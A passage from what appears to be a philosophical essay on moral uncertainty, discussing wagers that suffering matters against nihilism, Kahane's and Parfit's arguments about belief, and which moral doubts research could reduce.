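The value of moral inquiry depends almost entirely on its reliability, about which there is very little evidence. The book suggests looking at how often people have changed their minds after studying a question, and how much better their later choices seem to them. But a change of mind may be a mistake, as the book acknowledges in considering the objection that it may show overconfidence. Sinhababu's way of measuring the reliability of moral beliefs can at least set an upper limit. If philosophers split 70–30 on a question, for instance, at most 70% of them can be right, and the head of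 the foundation would have no use for the opinion of one picked at random.

The calculation also depends on there being an answer to find. A constructivist can replace the question "Which view is true?" with "Which view would I endorse on reflection?" The second question may be easier to answer, since the evidence is the person's own values. But if those values would support either view, further study will not yield the missing 4 units.

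### The wager that suffering matters

Some philosophers hope to deal with the most radical doubt, that nothing matters at all, without answering it. In a popular version, *Wagering with wisdom on will and worth*, the reasoning is that "If we're wrong, we lose nothing." Jacob Ross (2006), in *Rejecting ethical deflationism*, similarly argues that people deciding how to act should reject any theory on which no option is better than another, however probable the theory is. Applied to suffering, the wager runs:

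1. If nothing matters, it makes no difference whether I act as if suffering is bad.
2. If anything matters, suffering is bad.
3. So acting as if suffering is bad cannot turn out worse than acting as if it is not, and may turn out better.
4. So I should act as if suffering is bad, even if it probably is not.

If nothing matters, outcomes have no value at all, not even zero, so there is no number to multiply a credence by. O'Neill (2023), in *A Normativity Wager for Skeptics*, replies that a wager like this needs no multiplication. It requires comparing two ways of acting in each possible situation, and if nothing matters, neither is worse than the other. This answers the objection to line 3, but anyone who calculates expected values still has a problem, since a sum with a missing term has no total. MacAskill's *The Infectiousness of Nihilism* (2013) raises that problem and also argues that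 Ross's principle leads to circular preferences.

Line 2 leaves out rival moral views. On a retributivist view, it may be good for a torturer to suffer, and relieving the torturer's burn would make things worse. O'Neill compares this with the familiar objection to Pascal's wager on God that a different god might punish believers. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.9 that nothing matters, 0.06 that all suffering is bad and 0.04 that deserved suffering is good. Under the moral wager, this person can ignore the 0.9, but the ratio between the other two credences is still three to two.

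Kahane replies to a similar objection in *If Nothing Matters*. He says it is enough if people's beliefs about value are somewhat more likely to be broadly right than wholly mistaken, and he thinks anyone is entitled to assume that suffering is more likely to be bad than wonderful. O'Neill doubts that people are entitled to assume this. For undeserved pain, the assumption seems reasonable, because hardly anyone defends the view that it is better to leave the neighbour's burn untreated. But then this assumption is what supports the claim that suffering is probably bad if anything is, and the wager only removes nihilism from the comparison.

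The wager gives much weaker support to the principle of altruism. A patient who gives up the last painkiller loses something that matters if egoism is true, and a parent who gives it to a stranger instead of their own child does wrong if partiality is justified. Neither can assume that acting altruistically loses nothing, so they have to weigh the rival views in the ordinary way.

Line 1 leaves out people who care about suffering whether or not it objectively matters. Carlsmith imagines an angel called Martha who knows the truth about metaethics and offers you a deal. She will give you $100 if non-naturalist realism is true, and burn you, your family and a hundred innocent children alive if it is false. Someone who thinks realism has a 1 per cent chance of being true, and that nothing matters otherwise, should accept. On that view, the deal is worth a dollar on average, because the burning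 will happen only if nothing matters.

Almost nobody would accept, and most people don't seem to need to establish that realism is true before refusing. Some may refuse because they think suffering could matter in a purely natural world, in which case they should give that possibility some credence. But Carlsmith thinks people can refuse even if they are sure that the only alternative to realism is nihilism, the view that there are no facts about what anyone should care about. Nihilism doesn't imply that people should be indifferent to the children, because that would be another such fact.

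A realist can answer that if nihilism is true, this concern is unjustified, so it should not influence a decision about what one ought to do. Carlsmith replies that the realist is assuming that only "oughts" count, when a nihilist can still choose by asking what she wants. This reply refutes the claim that *we* lose nothing, since burned children are a terrible loss to anyone who loves them. But it does not show that a person who counts only justified concerns has made a mistake.

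This dispute makes no practical difference for ordinary burns, because the realist who wagers and the anti-realist who cares will both press the call button. It matters when people's views about what is right depend on their views about realism. Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.2 in realism. She thinks universal benevolence has a 0.8 chance of being correct if realism is true, and a 0.1 chance if realism is false and correctness depends on what she would endorse. Her overall credence in universal benevolence is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.24. If she acts as though realism were certain, she will act as though that credence were 0.8. She would then sacrifice much of her family's welfare for a view she thinks is probably false.

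Critics can also give realism no credence. *Why the Modesty Argument for Moral Realism Fails* mentions the reply that realism is too confused to bet on, and compares betting on it to praying to an "Omnibenevolent Square Circle". But this reply requires complete certainty that realism makes no sense, which is hard to justify when most philosophers in Bourget and Chalmers's survey favour realism.

### Wagers about belief

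Kahane's own wager is about what to believe. He argues from psychology that people care about most things because they think those things are worth caring about. If they really came to believe that nothing matters, many of their concerns would fade. That would do no harm if nihilism were true, but if it were false, they would stop responding to things that do matter. So people have a practical reason to avoid believing in nihilism and even finding out whether it is true.

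He expects that moral principles and long-term projects would disappear, but that hunger and the aversion to pain would survive because they don't depend on sophisticated beliefs. If he is right, a convinced nihilist would still pull a hand away from a hot stove but might stop caring about a neighbour's burn. Beardsley objects in *Can Pascal's Wager Save Morality from Ockham's Razor?* that someone who stops believing that suffering is bad independently of everyone's attitudes can still believe that it is bad, and so go on caring about it.

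Kahane's prediction can be tested, and the lives of error theorists seem to be evidence against it. He replies that most error theorists reject only morality, not all value, and that people can sincerely assert a radical view without really believing it. Both points are plausible, but if we assumed that any nihilist who still cared about strangers didn't really believe in nihilism, no evidence could count against the prediction.

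Beardsley prefers an argument of Parfit's that doesn't rely on psychology. If there are irreducibly normative truths, one of them is that we ought to believe in them. If there are none, there is nothing we ought to believe. So believing in them may be what we ought to do, and it cannot be something we ought not to do. The last step is doubtful, because one such truth might be that people ought not to think about them. Even if the argument works, it shows only that there are some reasons, and egoists and believers in universal benevolence already agree on that.

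O'Neill openly accepts this limit in a version meant for a sceptic who has no opinion about whether there are reasons or what they might be. It would lead the sceptic to try to act on whatever reasons there are, which would give her a motive for moral inquiry but no help with what to conclude.

### Doubts that could shrink and doubts that would remain

Some of the uncertainty about the two claims comes from questions that research or argument could settle, at least in part:

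| Doubt | What could reduce it | What would remain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which creatures suffer, and how much | Research on pain in people and animals | Whether their suffering is bad in itself |
| Whether a sensation can be unpleasant without being disliked | Pain experiments that measure the two separately | Which of them, if either, makes pain bad |
| Whether evolution or upbringing explains a moral belief | Research on the causes of moral beliefs | Whether that cause leads people to the truth |
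| Whether an argument for altruism is valid | Stating every premise and checking the proof | Whether to accept the premises |
| Whether a person's values are consistent | Comparing principles with cases | Disagreement between people whose values are consistent |

Research on the causes of moral beliefs probably won't settle a moral dispute on its own. Some psychologists think that people use a fast, emotional process to judge acts wrong apart from their consequences, and a slower, more deliberate one to weigh consequences. Brain scans offer some support for this view, though its details are controversial. Debunkers conclude that we should trust only the slower process, which would favour universal benevolence over special duties to one's family. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Kahane's objection that judging which consequences are bad seems to depend on emotion too. He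 raised much the same objection against de Lazari-Radek and Singer. Other studies suggest that people need emotion to make sensible decisions about their own lives, so an emotional origin may not discredit a belief.

People can also agree on the relevant facts and still disagree morally. Two people may agree that the death penalty deters nobody but disagree about whether it is right, because one of them thinks that some criminals deserve it. More research on deterrence would not settle their disagreement. Finding out that one of them was frightened, vengeful or personally involved might help, since most people, whatever their view of punishment, accept that such states distort judgement. Findings like these would be useful for Hutton's 2025 proposal that people withhold belief when an emotion looks unreliable.

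Argument can show more precisely where people disagree about a basic moral claim. The computer check of Gewirth's proof and Thomas's 2026 defence of Nagel both did this, though an egoist who rejects the disputed step in each is no closer to altruism.

Philosophers are also still working out how people should choose while such doubts last. Jacob Ross's publication list at USC Dornsife includes a 2025 article with Joe Horton, "Evaluative Uncertainty and Permissible Preference", and a 2026 handbook chapter, "Evaluative Uncertainty". A better rule would help the woman deciding between her brother and six strangers, but it would leave her credences at 0.6 and 0.4. To change them, she needs a reason to think that strangers matter more or less than she had supposed. If she already knows what their illnesses are like and her views are already consistent, it is hard to say what that reason could be.
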